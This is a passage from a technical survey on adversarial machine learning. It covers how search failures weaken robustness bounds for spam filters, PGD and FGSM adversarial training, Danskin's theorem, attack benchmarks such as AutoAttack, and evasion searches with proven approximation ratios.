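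For 1,000 malicious items and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 3 errors at $p_L=0$, 19 at $p_L=0.01$ and 126 at $p_L=0.1$. In the earlier example, a total hinge loss of 40 on the enlarged data meant at most 40 errors. That limit rises to 59 if the search fails one time in a hundred, and to 166 if it fails one time in ten.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic. A search that never fails needs no allowance, and the 3 comes only from the Chernoff approximation. If every item has the same failure rate, the exact binomial distribution gives 15 and 116 instead of 19 and 126. The allowance also covers harmless failures, where the search finds an evasion that costs more than the best one but the defender still records the error. A failure hides an error only when the search reports no evasion and a worthwhile one exists. If half the failures at $p_L=0.1$ are harmless, excluding them reduces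 the allowance from 126 to 69. With continuous features, the defender has to count only the harmful failures, because a numerical search almost never lands exactly on the optimum and $p_L$ would otherwise be close to 1.

### When failures come together

The Chernoff bound requires the failures to be independent. They are independent if the classifier is already fixed and the program draws separate random starting points for every message. Messages can have different failure rates, in which case the sum of those rates replaces $m\,p_L$.

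Li and colleagues suggest saving time by grouping similar malicious items and attacking only the centre of each group, but this can break the independence of search failures. Suppose the 1,000 items form 100 groups of ten, and a failed search on a group misses the attack on all ten members. At $p_L=0.1$ the expected number of missed attacks is still 100, but the bound now applies to the number of failed groups, which it limits to about 19.4. The allowance therefore rises from 126 errors to 194.

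Training is another source of dependence, because the classifier depends on which attacks the search found. For example, one training run in ten might leave a weakness that affects every message and that the search cannot detect, while the other nine leave none. The failure rate averaged over training runs would then be 0.1, giving an allowance of 126 missed attacks that is supposed to hold with 95% confidence. But one run in ten would have 1,000 missed attacks, so the allowance would hold in only 90% of runs.

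The bound does not require full independence. *The Multiplicative Version of Azuma's Inequality, with an Application to Contention Analysis* (Kuszmaul and Qi, 2021) proves the same tail bound for dependent outcomes, as long as the chance of each failure stays below its assumed limit whatever happened before. The hidden weakness violates this condition too. A failure on the first message shows that the weakness is present, so the chance of failure on the second rises from 10% to 100%.

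### A failure rate that changes during training

The rate in the formula must be the final classifier's, because a rate measured earlier can be far too low. Retraining removes the attacks that the search finds easily and leaves those it rarely finds. Suppose each message has two possible evasions, and each restart finds the better one for the attacker with probability $q=0.3$ and the other with $q=0.01$. Before retraining, ten restarts miss the best attack 2.8% of the time. Once RAD has blocked that attack, the other evasion becomes the best one, and ten restarts miss it 90% of the time. For 1,000 such messages, the correct allowance is then about 975 errors, but a defender who had measured $p_L$ on the original classifier would have used about 40.

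This need not happen, since retraining might close both routes at once or leave only evasions that cost too much. But the defender cannot tell from the search results alone whether it has, because the results are mostly empty both when the search fails 90% of the time and when the classifier has no weaknesses.

### Stopping when the search finds nothing

RAD stops after the first round in which the search finds nothing new, which can happen because the search failed. Suppose one message remains vulnerable because each retraining blocks one attack but allows another, and the search misses the attack 10% of the time. The chance that RAD stops on a miss within 20 rounds is 88%. The defender would then use a classifier on which the search failed, even though the search fails only 10% of the time.

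Kuszmaul and Qi found the same kind of mistake in a well-known analysis of how processors share work, which models the processors' requests as balls thrown into bins. Suppose there are nine balls and ten bins. A player can keep rethrowing eight of the balls until they all land in the same bin, and only then throw the last. The chance that the last ball lands on the other eight is about one in ten. The original analysis put it at no more than one in a hundred million because it ignored that the player can wait for a rare event, just as RAD waits for a round with no new attacks.

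The damage is limited if many messages are vulnerable and the failures are independent. With a 10% miss rate, three vulnerable messages all escape detection in only one round out of a thousand. To correct the bound, the defender sets a maximum number of rounds in advance and divides the permitted risk among them, so that with 95% confidence no round has more failures than the allowance. For 20 rounds, each gets a risk of 0.0025, and the allowance for 1,000 items rises from 19 to 24 at $p_L=0.01$ and from 126 to 138 at $p_L=0.1$. The correction is small, but $p_L$ must now limit the failure rate for every classifier that RAD trains along the way.

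A fresh search after training removes that requirement. The defender freezes the classifier, draws new starting points and attacks every malicious item again. The new draws had no influence on when RAD stopped, so the Chernoff bound applies to them directly. The number of malicious items that can evade the filter is at most the number of working attacks the fresh search finds plus $\delta(p)$, where $\delta(p)$ is calculated with the failure rate for this one classifier. Since the defender runs this search only once, it can use many more restarts than training did. If an attack has $q=0.01$, ten restarts miss it 90% of the time, but 459 restarts miss it 1% of the time.

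A fresh search that finds nothing is stronger evidence if the defender can bound the failure rate for each message separately. If the search misses each vulnerable message at most 10% of the time, the chance that it misses all of them is at most 1% when there are two or more. An average failure rate of 10% does not support this conclusion, because the search could always fail on 100 of the 1,000 messages and never on the others.

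If the fresh search finds new attacks, the defender can accept the higher error count or resume training. Resuming training and repeating the check until it finds no new attacks would bring back the original problem, unless the defender limits the number of checks in advance and divides the risk among them. The defender still cannot determine the search's failure rate by running a fresh search.

### What measurements of the failure rate can show

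Li and colleagues measured $p_L$ for several learning algorithms, with both binary and continuous features, and found that it fell towards zero quite rapidly as they added restarts. Li and Vorobeychik call the fall "remarkably fast" and conclude that relatively few restarts are enough. This is evidence that the exponentially slow cases are not typical of the classifiers they tested.

To record a failure, however, the experimenter must know what the best attack was, and with 2,000 word features, nobody can check every message. If the experimenter uses the best result from many restarts as the reference, missing an attack that none of them found does not count as a failure. The resulting error can be large. A thousand restarts would have about a 0.2% chance of finding the evasion that needs twenty particular words. The measured failure rate on such a message would therefore almost always be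 zero or measure only how often the search missed a weaker attack, while the true rate for ten restarts would be over 99.99%.

De Amorim's method has a similar weakness. One of its bounds uses the probability that a run reaches the best known solution, but he uses the same runs to select that solution and to estimate the probability. He therefore calls this step an approximation rather than a rigorous guarantee.

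The Good–Turing estimate, which de Amorim also uses, estimates the chance that the next restart will produce a new result as the fraction of restarts whose result occurred exactly once. If 100 restarts give three results that occurred once each, the estimate is 3%. If every result occurred at least twice, the estimate is zero, yet all 100 restarts had a 37% chance of missing an attack with $q=0.01$. The estimate also covers only the next restart, so an attack that restarts almost never find contributes almost nothing to it.

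Estimating how many solutions a search has missed requires further assumptions. *Estimating the Number of Stable Configurations for the Generalized Thomson Problem* (2015), a study of stable physical arrangements, assumes without proof that the regions of starting points leading to different solutions are all of much the same kind. This assumption is harder to defend after retraining, which has selectively removed attacks with large regions. Rules for establishing that a search has found every local optimum can also require many searches. According to *A stochastic optimization algorithm for analyzing planar central and balanced configurations* (2020), some need more searches than the square of the number of optima found, so 100 optima would require over 10,000 searches.

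Spammers may find an attack that hundreds of restarts missed, because they do not have to divide their effort among messages as the defender does. Ten restarts on each of 1,000 messages over 20 rounds amount to 200,000 searches, and an attacker could spend all of them on one message. An attack with $q=0.00001$ has a one in 10,000 chance of turning up in ten restarts, and an 86% chance in 200,000. An attacker who knows which phrases belong together in legitimate mail may not need random starts at all. The experiment with human participants is some evidence that spammers will not find such attacks, since people evaded the filter less effectively than the optimisation program did.

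The more reliable way to measure $p_L$ is to compare the search with an exact method where one exists. For a linear filter with yes-or-no features, an exact method is easy if the cost depends only on the number of changes. For each number $k$, the defender makes the $k$ changes that lower the score most, then picks the $k$ with the lowest total. With yes-or-no features, the cost function in Li and colleagues' main experiments, $\exp\big(\lambda\sqrt{\|x-x_i\|^2+1}\big)$, depends only on the number of changes. It equals $e^\lambda$ instead of zero for an unedited message, but subtracting that constant changes neither problem's solution.

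Exact attacks also exist for classifiers that combine many decision trees. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) gives one that uses a mixed-integer linear program, and also gives a faster approximate attack. The exact attack finds the smallest change that evades the classifier, so it suits an attacker with that goal rather than one who minimises $Q$. The counting argument behind the allowance also works for such an attacker, and does not need Lemma 4.1. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) notes that the exact attack can take up to an hour for one example, which makes it too slow for routine use in training.

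The defender can still check a random sample. At an hour each, 100 of the 1,000 messages would take about four days on one machine. If the defender's search matched the exact attack on all 100, its average failure rate on the final classifier would be below 3% with 95% confidence. The allowance would then be 45 errors. The overall confidence would be at least 90%, because the sample could be unrepresentative by chance or the final search could fail unusually often.

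## Adversarial training with gradient attacks that miss the worst case

RAD trains a new classifier in every round and keeps every attack it finds. This is slow for a large neural network, and with images, whose pixels can change by any small amount, RAD may keep finding new attacks forever. Researchers working on image classifiers mostly use adversarial training instead, which computes fresh attacks at every training step, adjusts the parameters slightly in response and discards the attacks. It searches for attacks by following the gradient of the loss upward, so it may stop at a local maximum that is not the worst case. A widely cited argument that the training works anyway contains an error that matters even when the attacks are exact.

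### Projected gradient descent inside the training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the version on which much later work builds. They aim to minimise the worst-case risk $R_{\max}$, where $S(x)$ contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of $x$ by at most $B$. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of training images.
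2. For each image $x$, start from a random point $x^0$ in $S(x)$ and repeat a fixed number of times: $$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^t+s\cdot\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, l(f_\beta(x^t),y)\big)\Big).$$
3. Take one gradient step on $\beta$, using the attacked images in place of the originals.

The attack in step 2 is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves every pixel by $s$ in the direction that would raise the loss, which is given by the sign of the gradient. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $B$ from its original value. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

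RAD's bound relied on the stored attacks and on a final check that found nothing new. Adversarial training has neither, so any guarantee must come from the attack. If step 2 found the true maximum, a low loss would show that no edit in $S(x)$ does much harm. With PGD, the loss is only $\hat R$, the risk under one attack.

Training on attacked images instead of the originals also assumes that the attack is exact. The original belongs to $S(x)$, so the maximum loss over $S(x)$ is at least the loss on the original. PGD, however, starts from a random point and can end on an image with lower loss than the original.

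Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD misses by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. It reached many peaks that were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjecture that attacks which use only gradients will not find much better peaks. If none of 100,000 random starts reaches a better peak, then with 95% confidence at most about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to one. This bound applies to the images and networks they tested, and it may not limit an attacker who searches in some other way.

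### Danskin's theorem

Even if the defender has the worst-case image, training on it could be a mistake, because a different image may become the worst case once $\beta$ changes. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s addresses this. Write $g(\beta,x')=l(f_\beta(x'),y)$ for the loss at an edited image, $\phi(\beta)=\max_{x'\in S(x)}g(\beta,x')$ for the worst-case loss, and $S^*(\beta)$ for the set of edits that reach the maximum. Suppose that $S(x)$ is compact, which for images means closed and bounded, and that $g$ has a gradient in $\beta$ that varies continuously with both $\beta$ and $x'$. Then the slope of the worst-case loss in any direction $h$ is

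$$\phi'(\beta;h)=\max_{x'\in S^*(\beta)} h^\top\nabla_\beta\, g(\beta,x').$$

If only one edit $x^*$ reaches the maximum, $\phi$ is differentiable and $\nabla\phi(\beta)=\nabla_\beta\, g(\beta,x^*)$. The defender can then compute the gradient of the worst-case loss by holding the worst-case image fixed and taking an ordinary gradient there.

Training a neural network usually meets neither of the theorem's conditions, a smooth loss and an exact maximiser. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and so put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on a kink. Because PGD may not find the exact maximiser, they apply the theorem to a smaller set of edits in which PGD's result is the worst. This supports the claim that training reduces the loss at the attack PGD found, but it does not establish what happens to the loss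 at edits outside the set.

An inexact attack can also stop training altogether. The spammer can edit the spam message that scores $+3$ down to $-0.5$. If the search misses this edit and returns the original message, the hinge loss and its gradient are both zero, so the filter does not change, even though the worst-case hinge loss is 1.5. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes the same kind of failure and gives a version of the theorem that allows kinks but still needs at least one exact maximiser. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD, but that the training seems to work well in practice, at least against the kind of change used in training.

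### An exact attack can still give a bad training step

Mądry and colleagues also state a corollary that when several edits tie for the maximum loss, a step against the gradient at any one of them reduces the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is nonzero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this corollary is false.

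The printed proof has a sign error. It shows that the worst-case loss rises along $+h$ at a rate of at least $\|h\|^2$, where $h$ is the gradient at one of the tied edits, but training moves along $-h$. For a smooth function, a rise along $+h$ implies a fall along $-h$, whereas at a kink the function can rise in both directions.

Lecture slides on this work by Cevher, one of its co-authors, use the loss $g(\beta,\delta)=\beta\delta$, where the attacker chooses $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1. The worst-case loss is $|\beta|$. At $\beta=0$, every $\delta$ gives the same loss. If the attack returns $\delta=1$, the gradient in $\beta$ is 1 and training lowers $\beta$, which raises the worst-case loss above zero whatever the step size. The example is a little unfair as a test of adversarial training, because $\beta=0$ already minimizes the worst-case loss and any step would raise it.

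A training step on the attack that PGD returns can raise the worst-case loss even when another step would lower it. Suppose a brightening attack and a darkening attack cause the same loss on one image, and near the current parameters their losses are $1+a+2b$ and $1+a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are parameters currently at zero. If PGD returns the brightening attack, a gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 moves the parameters to $a=-0.1$ and $b=-0.2$. The loss under brightening falls from 1 to 0.5, but the loss under darkening, now the worst case, rises from 1 to 1.1. Lowering $a$ alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

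Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), uses several attacks on each image. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts the method to text, describes it as a search for the best weighted combination of the attacks' gradients, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. In the example, the gradients are $(1,2)$ and $(1,-1)$. Weights of one third and two thirds give $(1,0)$, the shortest vector such weights can produce, and a step against it lowers $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. DDi can only balance the attacks it has, so if PGD never finds the darkening attack, DDi takes the same bad step.

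Even if exact ties are rare, near-ties cause the same trouble when the steps are large. If the darkening attack starts at a loss of 0.95 instead of 1, the step of 0.1 still raises the worst case, to 1.05, while a step of 0.01 lowers it to 0.96. Near-ties seem common, since Mądry and colleagues found many distinct peaks of similar height. That finding supports the view that PGD comes close to the maximum, but it also weakens the case for training on a single maximiser.

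The counterexample disproves the claim that every step helps, but it doesn't show that training fails. In the example with two attacks, the next step would respond to the darkening attack and bring the losses to 0.6 and 0.9, so the two steps together reduce the worst-case loss. When the loss is convex in the parameters, methods of this kind converge if their steps shrink at a suitable rate, even though single steps can increase the worst-case loss. For neural networks the evidence is mixed. Latorre and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 DDi increased robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But PGD did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics from each batch. They state that current theory cannot explain this.

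### Convergence when the attack is slightly wrong

The ties disappear if the attacker's problem has a single peak. In the previous section, the simplified objective $Q$ had this property when the classifier's score was convex. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, obtain it for some neural networks by making large edits expensive. Their attacker has no fixed budget and solves

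$$\phi_\gamma(\beta;x)=\max_{x'}\ \big\{\,l(\beta;x')-\gamma\,c(x',x)\,\big\},$$

where $l(\beta;x')$ is short for the loss at $x'$ and $\gamma$ sets the price of an edit. Training minimises the average $F(\beta)$ of this quantity.

Their convergence theorem has four main conditions. The cost must be continuous and at least as curved in $x'$ as half the squared distance. The gradients of the loss with respect to the parameters and the input must change at a limited rate. The penalty weight $\gamma$ must exceed $L_{xx}$, the largest rate at which the input gradient changes with the input. The variance of the stochastic gradients must be at most $\sigma^2$. The condition on $\gamma$ ensures that the attacker's objective has only one peak. The loss can curve upwards by at most $L_{xx}$, and the cost term bends the objective downwards by at least $\gamma$, so the objective is strongly concave,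 with curvature of at least $\gamma-L_{xx}$. Gradient ascent therefore approaches the peak quickly, and Danskin's theorem gives the true gradient there.

Now suppose the attack stops early, with an objective value up to $\varepsilon$ below the peak. Because of the curvature, the squared distance from the attack to the peak is at most $2\varepsilon/(\gamma-L_{xx})$. If the parameter gradient changes with the input at a rate of at most $L_{\beta x}$, the squared error in the training gradient is at most $L_{\beta x}^2$ times that distance. This is the last term in the theorem, which for $T$ training steps of a prescribed size gives

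$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\beta^t)\|^2\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_\phi\Delta_F}{T}}\;+\;\frac{2L_{\beta x}^2}{\gamma-L_{xx}}\,\varepsilon .$$

Here $\Delta_F$ bounds how far $F$ starts above its lowest value, and $L_\phi$ limits how fast its gradient changes. More training shrinks only the first term. With $L_{\beta x}=L_{xx}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the second term is 0.02 at $\gamma=2$ and 0.2 at $\gamma=1.1$, so the same search error makes this term ten times larger when $\gamma$ barely meets the condition.

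A small gradient shows that training has nearly settled, which can happen at a bad classifier. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks trained against PGD settle on predicting one class for every image. Sinha and colleagues get a guarantee on the loss itself from the definition of $\phi_\gamma$. For any edit that costs at most $B$,

$$l(\beta;x')\ \le\ \phi_\gamma(\beta;x)+\gamma B .$$

If the attack stops early, the defender has to add $\varepsilon$ to the right-hand side. The defender can bound this $\varepsilon$ from the search itself, unlike the failure rate of random restarts. For a strongly concave objective, $\varepsilon$ is at most the squared length of the gradient where the attack stopped, divided by $2(\gamma-L_{xx})$. For example, with $\gamma=2$, $L_{xx}=1$ and a remaining gradient of length 0.1, $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.005. If the attack reaches a value of 0.2 and the budget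 is 0.1, no permitted edit can raise the loss above 0.405. If the loss is cross-entropy, a loss below 0.69 means that the right class has more than half the probability, so no permitted edit causes an error.

This guarantee covers only small edits. As $\gamma$ rises, the simulated attacker changes the input less, and once $\gamma$ falls below $L_{xx}$ the method becomes a heuristic like PGD training. The guarantee does not cover ReLU networks at any $\gamma$, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst edit for them is NP-hard. They used smooth units instead. On MNIST, with the $\gamma$ they chose, the attacker's problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the guarantee's condition still failed for some. Their method matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against imperceptible attacks, but did worse against large ones.

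Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, keep the usual fixed budget. They measure how far an attack $\hat x$ is from finished by

$$C(\hat x)=\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ (x'-\hat x)^\top\nabla_x\, l(\beta;\hat x),$$

the largest further increase in the loss that the current gradient predicts within the budget. Suppose an image has two pixels, the budget is 1 and the gradient is $(3,-1)$. An attack that has changed the pixels by 1 and 0.5 could still lower the second pixel by 1.5, so $C=1.5$. Once that pixel reaches $-1$, $C$ is zero if the gradient has stayed the same.

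Their theorem covers attacks with $C(\hat x)\le\delta$. It assumes that gradients change at a limited rate, that sampling noise has limited variance, and that the loss is strongly concave in the input, with curvature of at least $\mu$, throughout the permitted set. The attack is then within a squared distance of $\delta/\mu$ of the worst edit, and the convergence bound again has a term that shrinks with training and a term proportional to the attack's error. *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale* (2022) uses the same relation in reverse to work out how accurate the attack must be for the training gradient to be close to the exact one.

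The concavity assumption is much harder to satisfy here than in Sinha and colleagues' setting, because there is no cost term to make the objective concave. A strongly concave loss has only one local maximum in the permitted set, but Mądry and colleagues found many, with lower loss between them. $C$ can then be zero at a local maximum that isn't the highest, so a defender who sees $C=0$ knows only that the attack has stopped improving.

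$C$ was still a useful empirical guide. Wang and colleagues found that lower values went with more damaging attacks, and that using attacks with low values late in training went with better final robustness. Strong attacks could even be harmful early in training, since replacing PGD with a much weaker one-step attack for the first 20 of 120 passes through the data produced a more robust network. They therefore designed a schedule that starts with weak attacks and gradually requires better ones. The convergence theorems do not predict any benefit from weak early attacks.

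Weak attacks also need less computation. Seven steps of PGD add seven gradient calculations to every training step. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) proves convergence for a faster training algorithm, using general results on optimisation with inexact gradients.

### Maximising the wrong loss

All these results concern a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy. The edit that maximises this loss can be harmless while another edit causes an error, as the earlier example with ten mail folders showed. The mismatch grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 folders, the classifier can choose the right one while giving it barely more than 0.1% of the probability, which is a loss of nearly 6.9. An edit that narrowly causes an error can have a loss of only 0.7.

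Training on such edits can carry a guarantee if they truly maximize the loss. Robey and colleagues object that it carries none, because the defender may be reducing the loss at harmless points while real errors remain elsewhere. But with logarithms to base 2, every error has a cross-entropy of at least 1, so the true maximum of the loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case error. If that maximum averaged 0.1 over the training images, attacks could cause errors on at most 10% of them. The guarantee fails because PGD may not find the maximum, and because the bound is useless when the average is 1 or more.

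The objection also does not apply to classifiers with only two classes, such as a filter that separates spam from legitimate mail. The edit that raises the cross-entropy most also lowers the correct class's probability most, and with two classes any probability below one half is an error.

For more classes, the remedy is to maximise a margin. If the network gives class $j$ a score of $f_j$, the attacker looks for the edit $x'$ and the wrong class $j$ with the largest value of

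$$M_j(x')=f_j(x')-f_y(x').$$

A positive maximum means that $x'$ causes an error, and a maximum of zero or less means that no permitted edit makes a wrong class score higher than the right one. In the ten-folder example, the harmless edit has a margin of $\ln(0.10/0.11)\approx-0.10$ and the harmful one has a margin of $\ln(0.51/0.49)\approx 0.04$, so the attacker now chooses the harmful edit. The defender still trains with cross-entropy at the chosen edit, so the two sides have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum.

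Robey and colleagues' attack, BETA, runs gradient ascent on the margin separately for each wrong class and keeps the best result, which takes nine searches per image on CIFAR-10. Their proposition holds for any network, but it requires the exact maximum over all nine classes. Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum of the margin, just as it can with cross-entropy, so BETA corrects the objective but does not remove the search error.

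### Training against a single-step attack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is PGD reduced to one step that uses the whole budget:

$$x'=x+B\cdot\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, l(f_\beta(x),y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst case if the loss is linear across the permitted set. Mądry and colleagues found it a reasonable training attack for small perturbation budgets, where the loss is often close to linear.

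At larger budgets, a network can resist FGSM by having a curved loss surface. Suppose that, along the direction of the gradient, the loss is 0.2 at the original image, 3 halfway to the edge of the budget and 0.1 at the edge. FGSM steps directly to the edge, where the loss is 0.1. PGD with small steps stops near the halfway point and finds the error. Training on the FGSM image does little to lower the peak in the middle.

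Mądry and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. Its accuracy was 90.3% on unaltered images, 95.1% on FGSM images and 0.0% on PGD images. An undefended network had 3.5% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD, so by that measure FGSM training did not improve robustness. Researchers call higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones label leaking. Mądry and colleagues attribute it to the narrow range of images that FGSM produces, which a network can learn to recognise. Accuracy was still 95.0% when FGSM started from a slightly altered image, so a defender who added this check would also have missed the network's vulnerability to PGD.

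The failure can come late in training. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, a smaller network trained with FGSM had 42.6% accuracy against ten-step PGD at its best point, which they identified with separate validation images. By the end of training, this had fallen to 1.5%. Accuracy against FGSM stayed at 94%, so a defender who monitored only that attack would have missed the drop.

### How much stronger attacks find

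In 2018, Uesato and colleagues ran tests that reduced one defence's accuracy from 75% to 0%. One of their attacks, SPSA, does not use the network's gradients, so it can attack a network whose gradients have become uninformative. It randomly nudges every pixel up or down, runs the classifier on the resulting image and on the image with the opposite nudges, and estimates the slope from the difference. It averages many such estimates, takes a step, and returns the image to the permitted set. Uesato and colleagues thought the choice of gradient-free method mattered little.

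When attacked with something stronger than their training attack, networks trained with several steps of PGD lose far less accuracy than networks trained with FGSM. The table compares each network's accuracy under its training attack with its lowest accuracy under the stronger attacks tried. For Robey and colleagues' networks, the accuracies are from the best point in training.

| Data and training attack | Under the training attack | Under the strongest attack tried | Source |
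|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 95.1% | 0.0% | Mądry and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 7-step PGD | 50.0% | 45.8% | Mądry and colleagues |
| MNIST, 40-step PGD | 93.2% | 89.3% | Mądry and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 10-step PGD | 46.7% | 43.6% | Robey and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 10-step BETA | 44.5% | 44.3% | Robey and colleagues |

A drop of a few points in accuracy can be a large relative increase in errors. On MNIST, running PGD with 100 steps instead of 40 and 20 random starts instead of one raised the error rate from 6.8% to 10.7%, an increase of more than half. The extra steps alone raised it to 8.2% and the extra starts alone to 9.6%, so the starts mattered more.

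In the last two rows, the network trained with PGD appears more robust than the one trained with BETA when each faces its own training attack, but their accuracies are within a point of each other under stronger attacks. At the networks' best points in training, training on the margin, as BETA does, mainly made the training attack a more accurate measure of robustness. The choice of loss mattered more by the end of training. PGD training on CIFAR-10 suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines. By the last pass, the PGD network's lowest accuracy had fallen to 39.5%, while the BETA network's was still 44.1%.

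No single attack is strongest on every network. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, left that final PGD network with 42.6% accuracy, so it missed errors that plain PGD found. Evaluators therefore combine attacks and count an image as robust only if all of them fail. The standard combination, AutoAttack, consists of four attacks.

Robey and colleagues ran AutoAttack on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks then available and found accuracies between 63% and 71%. BETA, with 30 steps and one start, gave accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's on all nine. A version of APGD that targets particular wrong classes did at least as well as BETA on every network, so the margin objective did not improve on the best existing attack. The close agreement is some evidence that these attacks miss few errors, particularly because Square Attack, one of the four attacks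 in AutoAttack, uses random search instead of gradients and so should not miss all the same errors as PGD.

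## Guarantees that do not require finding the best attack

Even when several strong attacks agree, they give only a lower bound on the worst-case risk. A defender can get an upper bound without finding the best attack. One way is a search that provably comes within a known factor of the smallest change that evades the classifier. Another is certification, which bounds the classifier's output over all permitted changes and needs no attack.

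### Searches with a proven approximation ratio

Suppose the attacker wants the cheapest evasion and gives up if it costs more than the budget $B$. For a given message, let $c^*$ be the cost of the cheapest evasion and $\hat c$ the cost of the evasion that the defender's search finds. The search has an approximation ratio of $\rho$ if $\hat c\le\rho c^*$ for every message. Then $c^*\ge\hat c/\rho$, so

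$$\hat c>\rho B\ \Longrightarrow\ c^*>B ,$$

and no evasion exists within the budget.

Suppose an attacker can change at most five words, and the search is guaranteed to find an evasion with at most twice the minimum number of changes (a ratio of 2). If the search finds an evasion with 11 changes, the minimum is at least 5.5, which rounds up to six, so the message is safe. If it finds one with nine changes, the minimum is between five and nine. An evasion with exactly five changes may exist, so the result is inconclusive, as it is whenever the search finds an evasion with six to ten changes. An evasion with five or fewer changes is a working attack.

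For an attacker with a budget, this rule can replace the allowance for missed attacks, which depended on the search's failure rate $p_L$. After training, the defender runs the search on every malicious item. Suppose that, out of 1,000 spam messages, the search finds evasions that use at most five changes for 60, six to ten changes for 90, and 11 or more for the other 850. Spammers with a budget of five changes can get at least 60 and at most 150 of these messages through. This limit is certain, whether or not the search's failures are independent.

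### Linear filters with yes-or-no features

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, proved a ratio of 2 for linear classifiers with yes-or-no features, provided that every change costs the same. Their search starts from a legitimate message, which the filter lets through, and makes it gradually more like the spammer's ideal message. It treats each difference from the ideal message as a change and repeats two steps:

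1. Undo any single change if the message still gets through without it.
2. Replace any two changes with one new change if the message still gets through.

The search stops when neither step is possible. It needs only the filter's decisions, so a spammer could run it by sending test messages to his own account.

To see why the ratio is 2, suppose the smallest evasion has $m$ changes, which together must lower the score by at least $G$. The best of these changes lowers it by at least $G/m$. Now suppose the search has stopped at a message with more than $2m$ changes, none of them shared with the smallest evasion. If every pair of these changes lowered the score by more than that best single change, then $m$ separate pairs would lower it by more than $G$. Any change left over would be unnecessary, and step 1 would have undone it. So some pair lowers the score by no more than the best single change,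 and step 2 would have replaced that pair with the single change. The search therefore cannot stop with more than $2m$ changes. If the two messages share some changes, the same argument works for the rest.

The search can still miss the evasion with the fewest changes. Suppose the score must fall by 10, two words lower it by 5 each, and three others lower it by 4 each. A search that reaches the message with the three weaker words stops there, because removing one leaves a reduction of only 8 and swapping two of them for a stronger word leaves only 9. It returns three changes, although the two stronger words would be enough.

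Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear spam filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median ratio of the found cost to the lowest cost was between 1.11 and 1.17, and the worst was 1.5. These figures exclude the runs in which the search could not get started, 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy. The rule needs the proven factor of 2, because 1.5 is only the worst ratio in these tests. With a budget of five, using 1.5 would make a found cost of nine appear to prove safety when it does not.

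When the simulated spammer could use 23,000 dictionary words, the attacks it found took a median of 23 word changes against the naive Bayes filter and 10 against the maximum entropy filter. If these attacks use at most twice the minimum number of changes, a message at the median is safe from up to 11 changes to those words under naive Bayes and up to four under maximum entropy.

A defender who knows the filter's weights does not need the factor-of-2 approximation when every change costs the same, because the exact minimum cost is easy to compute. An approximation would be more useful where costs differ or the filter is not linear, but Lowd and Meek's proof covers neither case. Li and Vorobeychik nevertheless describe the factor of 2 as holding for weighted costs. Lowd and Meek's search never replaces a single change with another, so with unequal costs it can stop at a change that costs 100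 when one that costs 1 would also work.

When edits use different amounts of the attacker's budget, the defender of a linear filter can get a bound by assuming that the attacker can make fractions of an edit. Suppose the filter blocks messages that score above 0 and the attacker has a budget of 5 units. One word lowers the score by 4 and uses 2 units, and another lowers it by 4 and uses 4 units. The best fractional attack uses all of the first word and three quarters of the second, which lowers the score by 7. Real edits are a subset of the fractional ones, so none within the budget can lower the score by more than 7, and a message that scores 8 will still be blocked. A message that scores 6 will also be blocked, because the budget covers only one of the words, but this bound fails to show it.

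Li and Vorobeychik also use a version of the search on non-linear classifiers, but say it has no guarantee there. In the filter that treats "account" and "statement" as legitimate only when they appear together, the search could stop at 11 other changes because adding either word alone leaves the attacker worse off. Under the rule, the message would then count as safe from an attacker with a budget of five, although adding both words might be enough to evade the filter.

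### Classifiers with a convex region

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the approach beyond linear classifiers for continuous features. It covers any classifier whose blocked inputs or permitted inputs form a convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. This includes linear classifiers and detectors that flag everything outside a sphere around normal traffic. The cost of an edit is a weighted sum of the absolute changes to the features.

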